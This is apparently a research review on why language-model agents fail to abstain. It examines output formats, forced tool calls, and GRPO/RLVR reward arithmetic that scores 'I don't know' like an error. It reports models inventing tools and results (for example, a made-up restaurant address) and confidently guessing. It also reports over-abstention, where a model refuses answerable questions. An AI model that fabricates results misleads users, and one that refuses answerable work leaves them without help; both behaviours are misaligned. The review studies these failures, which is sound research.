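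Restricting the decoder did help by turning unreadable text into valid entries. Across the experiment, it corrected 698 wrong answers on questions with no suitable tool, and in 545 of these cases the earlier output had contained no readable answer. Lee also tested a version that let the models write freely but cut them off after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the cut-off reduced correct abstention by 20 points, and restricting the decoder restored 19.5 of them. Accuracy across both kinds of question rose by an average of 7.7 points compared with free writing, so a developer who looked only at that figure could miss the lost abstentions. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose fewer abstentions.

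### Too many abstentions

The wording and position of an escape option also affect how often models use it. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took questions about long passages and deleted the correct answer to two in every five. In the first format, the model matched five questions to a shared list of answers, and the instructions allowed "none" although the list did not include it. In the second, each question had its own options, including a printed "none of these". Qwen3-32B answered 99% of the unanswerable questions in the first format and 52% in the second. All 11 models gave fewer false answers with the printed option, so open-weight models can use an escape option in some formats. The two formats also differ in how many questions and options the model handles at once, so printing the option may not explain the whole difference.

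The printed option also led 10 of the 11 models to decline more answerable questions. For Qwen3-32B, this over-abstention rose from 0% to 11%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a larger effect on true/false questions. Adding "Unknown" as a third choice led three models to abstain on 34.5% of them, including many they had previously answered correctly, which lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with a random, unrelated word had a similar effect, so at least some of these abstentions came from the presence of a third choice rather than from doubt. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on multiple-choice questions about science and medicine.

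Abstention rates can be misleading when abstaining is the only answer a prompt offers. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) asked four models unanswerable questions about pictures, such as what a mechanical horse eats. The models could always reply "5" to abstain. For pictures of fictional figures, GPT-4.1 abstained on 14% of questions when the prompt also listed four wrong answers and on 79% when it did not. LLaVA, a small open-weight model, went from 0% to 95%. But without the four answers, LLaVA also abstained on 97% of ordinary questions that had an answer. The prompt still asked for an option number and mentioned only "5", so a model could score well on unanswerable questions just by following the format. Tests of any option to abstain, including an agent's action for stopping or reporting a fault, therefore need answerable questions as well.

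### The cost of having to call a tool at once

A format can also keep a model from working out the answer. When a developer forces function calling, the model must reply with a tool call and may have no room to reason first. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 hard competition mathematics problems. The model solved 60% when it reasoned in free text, 34% when it had to fill in a long JSON form, and 10% when it had to submit the answer through a tool call. The median reply was 752 tokens in free text and 328 with the forced call.

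GPT-4o-mini solved only 10% of the problems when it was forced to call the tool, though it could solve far more under other conditions. When the tool was optional, it used it only eight times and solved 57%. When it could reason in one turn and call the tool in the next, it solved 59%. The larger GPT-4o fell from 56% to 17% when its form had only an answer field, and rose to 59% when Fan added a reasoning field. GPT-4o-mini lost only about five points with the answer-only form, so the lack of a reasoning field may not fully explain its low score with forced calls.

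All these questions have an answer, so the experiment doesn't measure abstention. But it does suggest that a format can contribute to a model overlooking a problem. A refund agent that has to issue a call before it can compare the order number with the shop's records may miss a problem it would otherwise have found.

More capable models perform almost as well when they have to fill in a form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 89% of the mathematics problems with or without the long form. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with the form, mostly because it ran out of space, and it reached 84% when the limit was four times as high. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that a request for structured output made every open-weight model tested worse at reasoning and writing, while recent closed models lost little. Most of the loss came from the request in the prompt, and enforcing the format in the decoder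 added little. Fan tested forced function calling only on GPT-4o-mini, so the drop to 10% shows a risk for small models without a reasoning trace and is not an estimate for current agents. On hard tasks, letting a model reason before it fills in the form recovers most of the loss.

### An unneeded tool can suppress a known answer

Making a tool available can change what a model says, even if the model can still reply in text. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions from ten subjects, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without any tool, and 63.5% correctly when they had a tool from the same subject that could not help, such as one that looks up astronomical data.

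Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the unneeded tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when given a tool for current weather it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0%, but it called the tool in 76% of trials, so some of its errors probably came from misusing it. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed. The effect depends on the model, and neither size nor general ability predicts it well.

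Flash-Lite is over-abstaining here. It can answer the question, and the format allows it to, but it appears to treat the tool as the limit of what it may discuss. A test that checked only whether the model avoided calling an irrelevant tool would give it a high score. Paturi and colleagues asked each question once per condition and used a Gemini model as the judge, but a drop of 76 points is too large to explain by chance.

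Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. The average across the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. However, GPT-OSS 20B called the tool in 72% of the trials that needed it, down from 94%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on those trials fell from 95% to 87%. A tool can also make a model less likely to decline. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues found in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) that refusals of harmful requests in conversation may not carry over to tool calls.

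## Why does reinforcement learning make models abstain less, even when they are allowed to?

Several open-weight models in the form-filling experiments hardly ever used the escape option, even though every field had one. One likely reason is that the simplest form of RLVR gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so training gradually makes the model guess more.

### One training step

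Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. The model produces a group of answers to the same task, a program scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the others. In the usual form, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is the answer's score, m is the group's mean score and s is its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push.

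Suppose a customer returns part of an order and the refund agent has to work out the amount. It makes eight attempts. In three it gives the correct amount and scores 1. In four it gives a wrong amount and in one it answers "I don't know", and all five score 0. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| Answer | Number in the group | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct amount | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
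| Wrong amount | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training discourages the abstention as strongly as each wrong amount. This step would make the abstention more likely only if it scored more than 3/7, the average score of the other seven answers. That equals the abstention threshold for L = 0 when the chance of being right is 3/7.

GRPO reinforces lucky guesses more strongly on harder tasks. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), who introduce the web-agent training method *PRO-CUA*, count this as a benefit because it concentrates learning on the situations the agent finds hardest. That is reasonable when the one success shows some skill, but if it was luck, training reinforces the guess more than it would reinforce a correct answer to an easy question.

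The effect probably spreads from task to task because, unlike a wrong amount on a particular order, "I don't know" is the same reply to every question. Training that makes this reply slightly less likely on thousands of answerable questions is likely to make it rarer on unanswerable ones too. The objective that He and colleagues use slows this change but doesn't stop it. It limits how far one update can shift the probability of an action, and it penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, which helps to preserve whatever tendency to abstain that copy had.

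### Impossible tasks give no signal

If a task has no correct answer, all eight attempts score 0, whether the agent reports that the order does not exist or makes up an amount. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. A training set can therefore contain many ill-posed tasks without offsetting the pressure against abstaining that comes from the other tasks. Many training sets contain few ill-posed tasks anyway because developers screen them out, as with SCALECUA.

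Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a reply that the model never samples. If a model abstains once in 1,000 answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight sampled answers contain an abstention. A developer who starts rewarding abstention at that point will have few abstentions to reward, and may first have to make them more frequent by other means, for instance by training the model on written examples.

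### When a refusal breaks the format

In an action-only format, an abstention in words can score lower than an error. He and colleagues compare their method with a simpler one that works this way. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and a program checks them against the action taken in an earlier successful attempt. The reward is

0.1 × (1 if the output parses, otherwise 0) + 0.9 × (1 if the action matches, otherwise 0).

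An output parses only if it has the right markers and a structured action that specifies the action type, any text to enter and a position on the screen. A matching click scores 1, and a wrong click in the correct format scores 0.1. The sentence "I can't find order 48213" scores 0 because it neither parses nor matches.

The format term is small and sensible, since a harness cannot carry out an action it cannot parse. But it makes refusals score lower than errors, when the two would otherwise score the same. In a group with three matching clicks, four wrong ones and one written refusal, the wrong clicks get an advantage of −0.73 and the refusal gets −0.95.

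The difference is far larger when every click is wrong. Without the format term, such a group would give no signal. With it, seven wrong clicks score 0.1 each and the refusal scores 0, so each wrong click gets an advantage of +0.38 and the refusal gets −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 into a strong push against the one reply that mentioned a problem. In versions of GRPO that leave out this division, the refusal's advantage would be only −0.09. The experiment applied the rule-based reward only to steps from successful attempts, so the agent did not train on impossible tasks this way. A hard step could still produce a group like this.

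PRO-CUA's own reward has no format term. A second model looks at the screenshot and the proposed action and judges, yes or no, whether the action is correct and advances the task. This worked well for ordinary tasks. The smaller of two agents went from completing 27.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, to 42.4%. The agent has eleven actions, none of them for declining or asking, but the one that ends the task includes a written answer, which the agent could use to report that the order does not exist. However, the grader is instructed to reject any action that does not bring the agent closer to the goal, and if it applied this rule literally, it would reject an honest report. PRO-CUA did not test such cases. It also excluded websites that block automated visitors from both training and testing, which is practical but removes tasks where the agent would have had something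 to report.

### Training with "I don't know" on offer

The arithmetic predicts that a model will stop abstaining even when the prompt allows it. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by training four small open-weight models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it did not know the answer, and the models could reason in text before answering.

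In ordinary training, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Shi and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each score with a second network's prediction of it, whereas GRPO uses a group average. A refusal and an error on the same problem still fall short of that prediction by the same amount.

They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains math word problems that people had made unanswerable, and SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The third set, SUM, contains versions of the competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote by deleting or blurring a key fact, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. In one example, a runner's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre and double the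 amount for each further one, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race. People checked all 246 SUM test problems.

After ordinary training, every model refused fewer unanswerable questions on every test set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% to 8% on UMWP. The trained models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 16%, and were 2% or less in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set.

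Before training, none of these models refused more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average, so reinforcement learning removed most of an ability that was already weak. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so "cannot be determined" did not count as abstaining. Some of the measured fall could therefore be a change of wording, although the prompt asked for "I don't know" every time.

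### Replacing a tenth of the data

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones from o3-mini, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table shows the percentage of refusals after ordinary training and after training on this mix. The last column gives average accuracy over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | Accuracy, answerable |
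|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 34 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49 → 47 |

The remedy worked in three of the four models. The two instruction-tuned ones, which had already been trained to follow requests, often reached a high refusal rate within the first 50 of the 200 training steps. This quick recovery suggests that the models could already detect many of the faults and that the earlier reward had not encouraged them to report those faults, though they may also have learned to detect faults during those steps.

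Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect on any of the models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed at 10% either, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% at 30%. This fits the idea that a model must produce some refusals before training can reinforce them, though Shi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Most of the losses in accuracy were between 0 and 5 percentage points, but on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the four models lost between 3 and 10 points. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from about 36% to 25%. Accuracy alone does not show whether the models became worse at mathematics or refused problems they could have solved. Flaws in the training data may have led to some refusals of solvable problems. When two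 of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems, they accepted only 87%. If some of the rest were still answerable, training rewarded the models for refusing them.

The models refused 99% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions, even though they had trained only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they used none of SelfAware's answerable questions, and all their answerable tests were mathematical, so the refusal rate could reflect either good judgement or severe over-abstention.

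The remedy also leaves part of the incentive problem in place. With the new data, the model earns a reward for recognizing that a task is ill-posed, but refusing an answerable problem still earns 0, the same as an error. If the model judges a problem to be sound but is unsure of its solution, it therefore still does best by guessing. In the refund example, the agent would learn to report a missing order but would still have no incentive to report that it was unsure of the amount.

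### The effect of each training stage

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and the last is often reinforcement learning with a checking program. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention after each stage for one family of models and compared reasoning models with the models they came from. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others ask about events after the model's training or leave out needed information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The researchers also made new questions by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

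The models answered in free text. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels in 88% of cases. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counted as abstaining. The main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained on the questions that called for it.

Reasoning training lowered recall by an average of 24 percentage points in two pairs of models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66%, while a version fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 46%. Qwen2.5 32B scored 71%, while its reasoning version, s1.1, scored 43%. Both reasoning versions were slightly more accurate on answerable questions. They also abstained less on mathematics and science problems, where reasoning training helps most.

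This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it may seem, because both reasoning versions learned by imitating written solutions, with no reinforcement learning in that step. Those solutions always end in an answer, so the models may have learned to always give one. The test set-up may also have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues added "Final Answer" after s1.1's reasoning to make it reply, which leaves less room for a reply such as "this question lacks information".

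The direct test used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and teaches the model to imitate example replies. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two replies, and RLVR comes last. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Stage | 8B: abstention recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy |
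|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| Preference training | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| RLVR | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger. The drop fits the theory, but it could be noise, because it is small, the judge is imperfect and the comparison covers only one model of each size. Preference training added ten points at both sizes, which shows that later training can improve abstention. Part of that gain may come from Tülu's training data, which included examples similar to some of the benchmark's questions.

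Shi and colleagues found a much larger effect than Kirichenko and colleagues, and several differences between the studies may explain why. Shi's team trained only on mathematics problems and accepted only one phrase as a refusal, while Kirichenko's counted any clear expression of doubt. Tülu 3 had also learned from examples of declining to answer before RLVR began. The two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can nearly eliminate a weak habit of abstaining but may weaken a stronger one only slightly. Nobody has yet varied these conditions in a single experiment.

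Two further results help distinguish failing to notice a problem from failing to report it. When the judge also read the reasoning traces, it found more expressions of doubt than in the final answers alone. The models often wrote that information was missing and then gave a definite answer anyway. Some of this doubt may not be real, because s1.1 learned to interrupt itself with "Wait" and question its own work, and the judge also marked more answerable questions as abstentions when it read the traces. Separately, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a large loss of precision, so training had evidently not erased the ability to abstain.

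The models in AbstentionBench all date from 2024 and early 2025, and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its scores are useful for comparing stages of training but are weak evidence of how often current models abstain. Even among these older models, the reasoning models differed from one another, and OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, as high as the non-reasoning Llama 3.3 70B.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

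Reinforcement learning favours false answers, but many of them originate in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pretrained model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The proof considers a hypothetical test that sorts statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by the probability the model assigns to each. The share of falsehoods in the model's output is at least about twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly. The model cannot correctly sort facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, if it has not seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

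Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual grading discourages it. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the question. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent fixes software and gets credit only if its code passes the tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies, and its scale may still put "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

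Leaderboards can also discourage developers from rewarding abstention during training, because the resulting model might rank lower. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

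They also tried a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, since some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject the method. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors or the reward for abstaining in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. Moon's experiments suggest that small models would need training before they responded to such a statement.

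Kalai and colleagues prove mathematically what accuracy scores reward, but they do not show how companies decide which models to release, which is harder to establish. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so these scores do not determine every release decision.

### Large differences between current models

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 50%.

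In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test. Knowing more facts evidently does not make a model more willing to admit what it does not know.

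We cannot tell why the rates differ, because the models have different developers, data, rewards and effort settings. But the 4% rate makes it unlikely that modern training inevitably produces a model that guesses. The test also covers facts rather than actions, so a model with a low rate might still issue a refund when it cannot find the order.

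## Does training without written reasoning do more damage than training with it?

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on the same model and found that training with written reasoning did more damage. The model that learned to reason before acting invented or misused tools far more often than the one that learned to act directly. One might expect the opposite, because an agent that has to act without writing anything first has nowhere to work out that a task is impossible.

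### Requests for missing tools

Yin and colleagues built a test from 296 tools for jobs such as web search, payments and healthcare. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from memory. In the no-tool task, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the wrong-tool task, the user describes a need without naming a tool, and the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model can't fulfil any of these requests, so it should say it lacks the right tool.

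The model can say that the tool is missing, because it can reply in ordinary text. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead claimed to have used a restaurant-finding tool and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies, counting a reply as a hallucination if the model claimed that the missing tool existed, tried to call or build it, or simply answered the request. Yin and colleagues checked some of these judgements by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but give no figure.

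### The matched comparison

Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that each require several tool calls. They compared a run in which the model wrote out its reasoning before acting with one in which it called tools directly, using the same training data, reward function and settings. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent and the reward on SynTool validation tasks.

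| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No-tool task | Wrong-tool task | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After direct tool-use training | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| After think-then-act training | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Both kinds of training made the model worse at declining. Direct training added about 20 hallucinations in 296 replies on the no-tool task and 26 on the wrong-tool task, increases small enough that chance may explain part of them. Think-then-act training added 164 and 134 respectively, which is far too many to be due to chance.

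A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain this, because the think-then-act model lost less than three points on each of two instruction-following tests. Its score on a test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so a developer who tested it only on tasks where the right tools were available would see a clear improvement.

The damage was also hard to repair. A line in the prompt forbidding tools that the model had not been given lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training, which taught the model to favour an honest admission over an invented result and a real tool call over a needless refusal, lowered the two rates to 55.8% and 71.4%. But the reward also fell from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of what the model had gained. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, which is a strong claim to base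 on one preference-training recipe and one model.

### Mathematics training and thinking modes

The problem also appears after training without tools. When Yin and colleagues trained the model only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it hallucinated more often on both tool tasks as it got better at mathematics. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell after similar training on harder mathematics, as described above.

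They then compared released models with and without reasoning. Some pairs consist of an ordinary model and one trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Others are separate ordinary and reasoning versions from the same developer. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off.

| Model | Type of pair | No-tool task (%) | Wrong-tool task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | R1 solutions | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
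| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 solutions | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Switch | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Switch | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Separate versions | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Separate versions | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Separate versions | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Separate versions | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

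The hallucination rate is higher with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the difference varies widely. Models that can switch reasoning on and off give the cleanest comparison because the weights stay the same. On the no-tool task, Qwen3-8B hallucinated 16 times with reasoning and 12 times without it. On the wrong-tool task, it hallucinated 168 times with reasoning and 107 times without it, but the prompts also differed. Reasoning models were told to think first and then call functions, which may have encouraged some of the extra calls.

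Reasoning doesn't have this effect in every model. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) gave models simulated videos of physical events, such as a falling ball, and asked about the outcome. Half the cases were unanswerable because a wall hid the outcome, the video ended too early or the question made no sense. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of these cases with thinking and 34% without, but Qwen3-VL abstained less often in its thinking version (29%) than in its ordinary one (38%). Reasoning made little difference to two models tested in *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' statements against a reference world. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and with a high reasoning budget, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% with the largest budget.

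### Did reasoning do the damage, or did the model just learn more?

Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to 90.2% mostly to the reasoning step, because it was the only planned difference between the two runs. But the model also learned more with think-then-act training, which raised its reward by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for direct training. If getting better at SynTool itself makes a model use tools too readily, the think-then-act model would hallucinate more for that reason alone.

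A rough calculation suggests that this is part of the explanation. On the no-tool task, the hallucination rate rose by 1.1 percentage points for each 0.01 of extra reward in the direct run and by 2.4 points in the think-then-act run. On the wrong-tool task, the figures are 1.5 and 2.0, although the second might be higher if the rate had not already reached 100%. Reasoning therefore seems to increase hallucination by more than the extra learning explains, but only if hallucinations rise linearly with reward, and there is no particular reason why they should. A fairer test would use the think-then-act model from the point in training when its reward had only reached 0.28.

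Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, attributes the damage to the reward rather than the reasoning. On this view, the mathematics run taught the model to produce a number every time, and it carried the habit over to requests it should decline. This explains well why mathematics training affects tool use at all, but it can't by itself explain the gap between the two SynTool runs, which used the same reward. The two explanations are compatible, though. Each SynTool task comes with the tools it needs, so neither run rewarded the model for reporting a missing one, and the run that learned more from this reward may also have learned more of its bias.

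### The direct run was not action-only

Direct training removed the reasoning trace, but the model still ended each task by writing its answer as text, and the test accepted a plain sentence saying that the tool was missing. A refund agent trained this way could still tell the employee "I can't find order 48213", which it couldn't do in an action-only format.

The comparison is therefore evidence against the version of the action-only hypothesis that attributes the main damage to training a model to act without reasoning first. It doesn't test what happens when a program parses every output as an action throughout training. To test that, an experimenter would have to train two copies of a model to the same reward, allowing only one to write a reply, and then give both a way to object. Repeating the experiment with a reward for correct objections would show how much of the damage comes from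 the reward.

The result also comes from a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already hallucinating on a third to a half of the requests before training. A model with a starting rate of 1%, like Kimi K2, might respond differently. Still, the experiment suggests that letting an action-only agent reason before it acts may not fix it. If nothing rewards the agent for reporting a problem, written reasoning may give it more room to justify acting anyway.

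### Does the model still notice the problem?

A model that invents a tool may have failed to detect that the tool was missing, or it may have detected this and invented one anyway. To investigate this, Yin and colleagues compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, before and after the mathematics training. Similarity, where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. They describe this drop as a collapse.

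However, a hidden state can change without losing information. The pattern also differed after training on SynTool, when tool requests and mathematics problems drifted by similar amounts. These measurements show that training changed how the model processes tool requests, but they don't show that the model can no longer tell when a tool is missing.

A linear probe tests a model's hidden state for a specific piece of information, such as whether a question has no answer. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers often report the probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unanswerable question than to a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

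In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five reasoning models working through SUM, the set of competition problems with missing or contradictory information. They prompted the models to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. For each problem, they applied the probe to the output of one layer's attention step at many points in the trace and averaged its predictions.

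| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems (%) | Probe AUROC | Abstained after a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 0.88 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 0.91 | 73.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 0.91 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 0.93 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 0.94 | 78.2 |

R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only a sixth of the unanswerable problems, even though the probe could usually distinguish them from answerable ones. Without retraining, the same probes scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on UMWP, whose unanswerable problems were written by people. This suggests the probes were probably not just detecting the style of the model that rewrote the SUM problems.

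The models sometimes failed to abstain without giving a false answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B made up an answer to 28% of the unanswerable problems and was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on another 55%. Liu and colleagues interrupted such traces at the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of these cases, the model said "I don't know" at least once. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were mostly correct. This test is weaker because the models were told that something was wrong.

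The last column of the table shows the results when a program acted on the probe's output. Once the predicted probability passed a threshold, the program inserted a warning that information might be missing and a strict instruction not to guess. It could also end the reasoning early. Accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than three points. The probe's signal is useful to a program outside the model, but this doesn't show that the model itself was using it.

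It is also unclear when the models noticed the problem. The probe is applied to the trace as the model writes it, so it may partly be detecting sentences such as "the problem lacks sufficient information". Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, which could reflect either the models noticing the problem or the probe detecting such sentences. The AUROC figures also cover all the test problems, including those on which the model correctly abstained, so detection may be worse on the problems where it should have abstained but didn't.

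### Signals before the first word

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, read the hidden state at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, so their method did not depend on the trace. They gave six models tasks ranging from small sums to questions about invented historical events, and labeled each task by whether the model failed it without tools. A probe trained on 900 tasks predicted these failures on 2,250 others with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

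Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool was less reliable. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described tool calls but never made a valid one. When a program read the probe and started the reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the six models made 38% fewer tool calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy.

A model may encode that a task needs a tool without encoding that the tool is missing. For example, a refund agent's internal state may reflect the need to look up order 48213 but not the fact that the order does not exist. The probe may also be responding to simpler features of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out, and a probe they trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones worked almost as well at some settings.

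Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, checked for such shortcuts with misleadingly worded requests. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a database search, but also states the number the user wants. Probes that predicted whether a request needs outside information, a calculation or a change to some other system beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 percentage points. The probes also did much better than the models themselves did at classifying the requests in words, but that comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests and the models were given four examples.

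### A readable signal may go unused

A probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but the rest of the network may not use it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) checked their method by training a probe to tell whether a request was longer than average for its type. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, about as high as the probes for unanswerable problems, but this isn't evidence that the model "knows" it should treat long requests differently.

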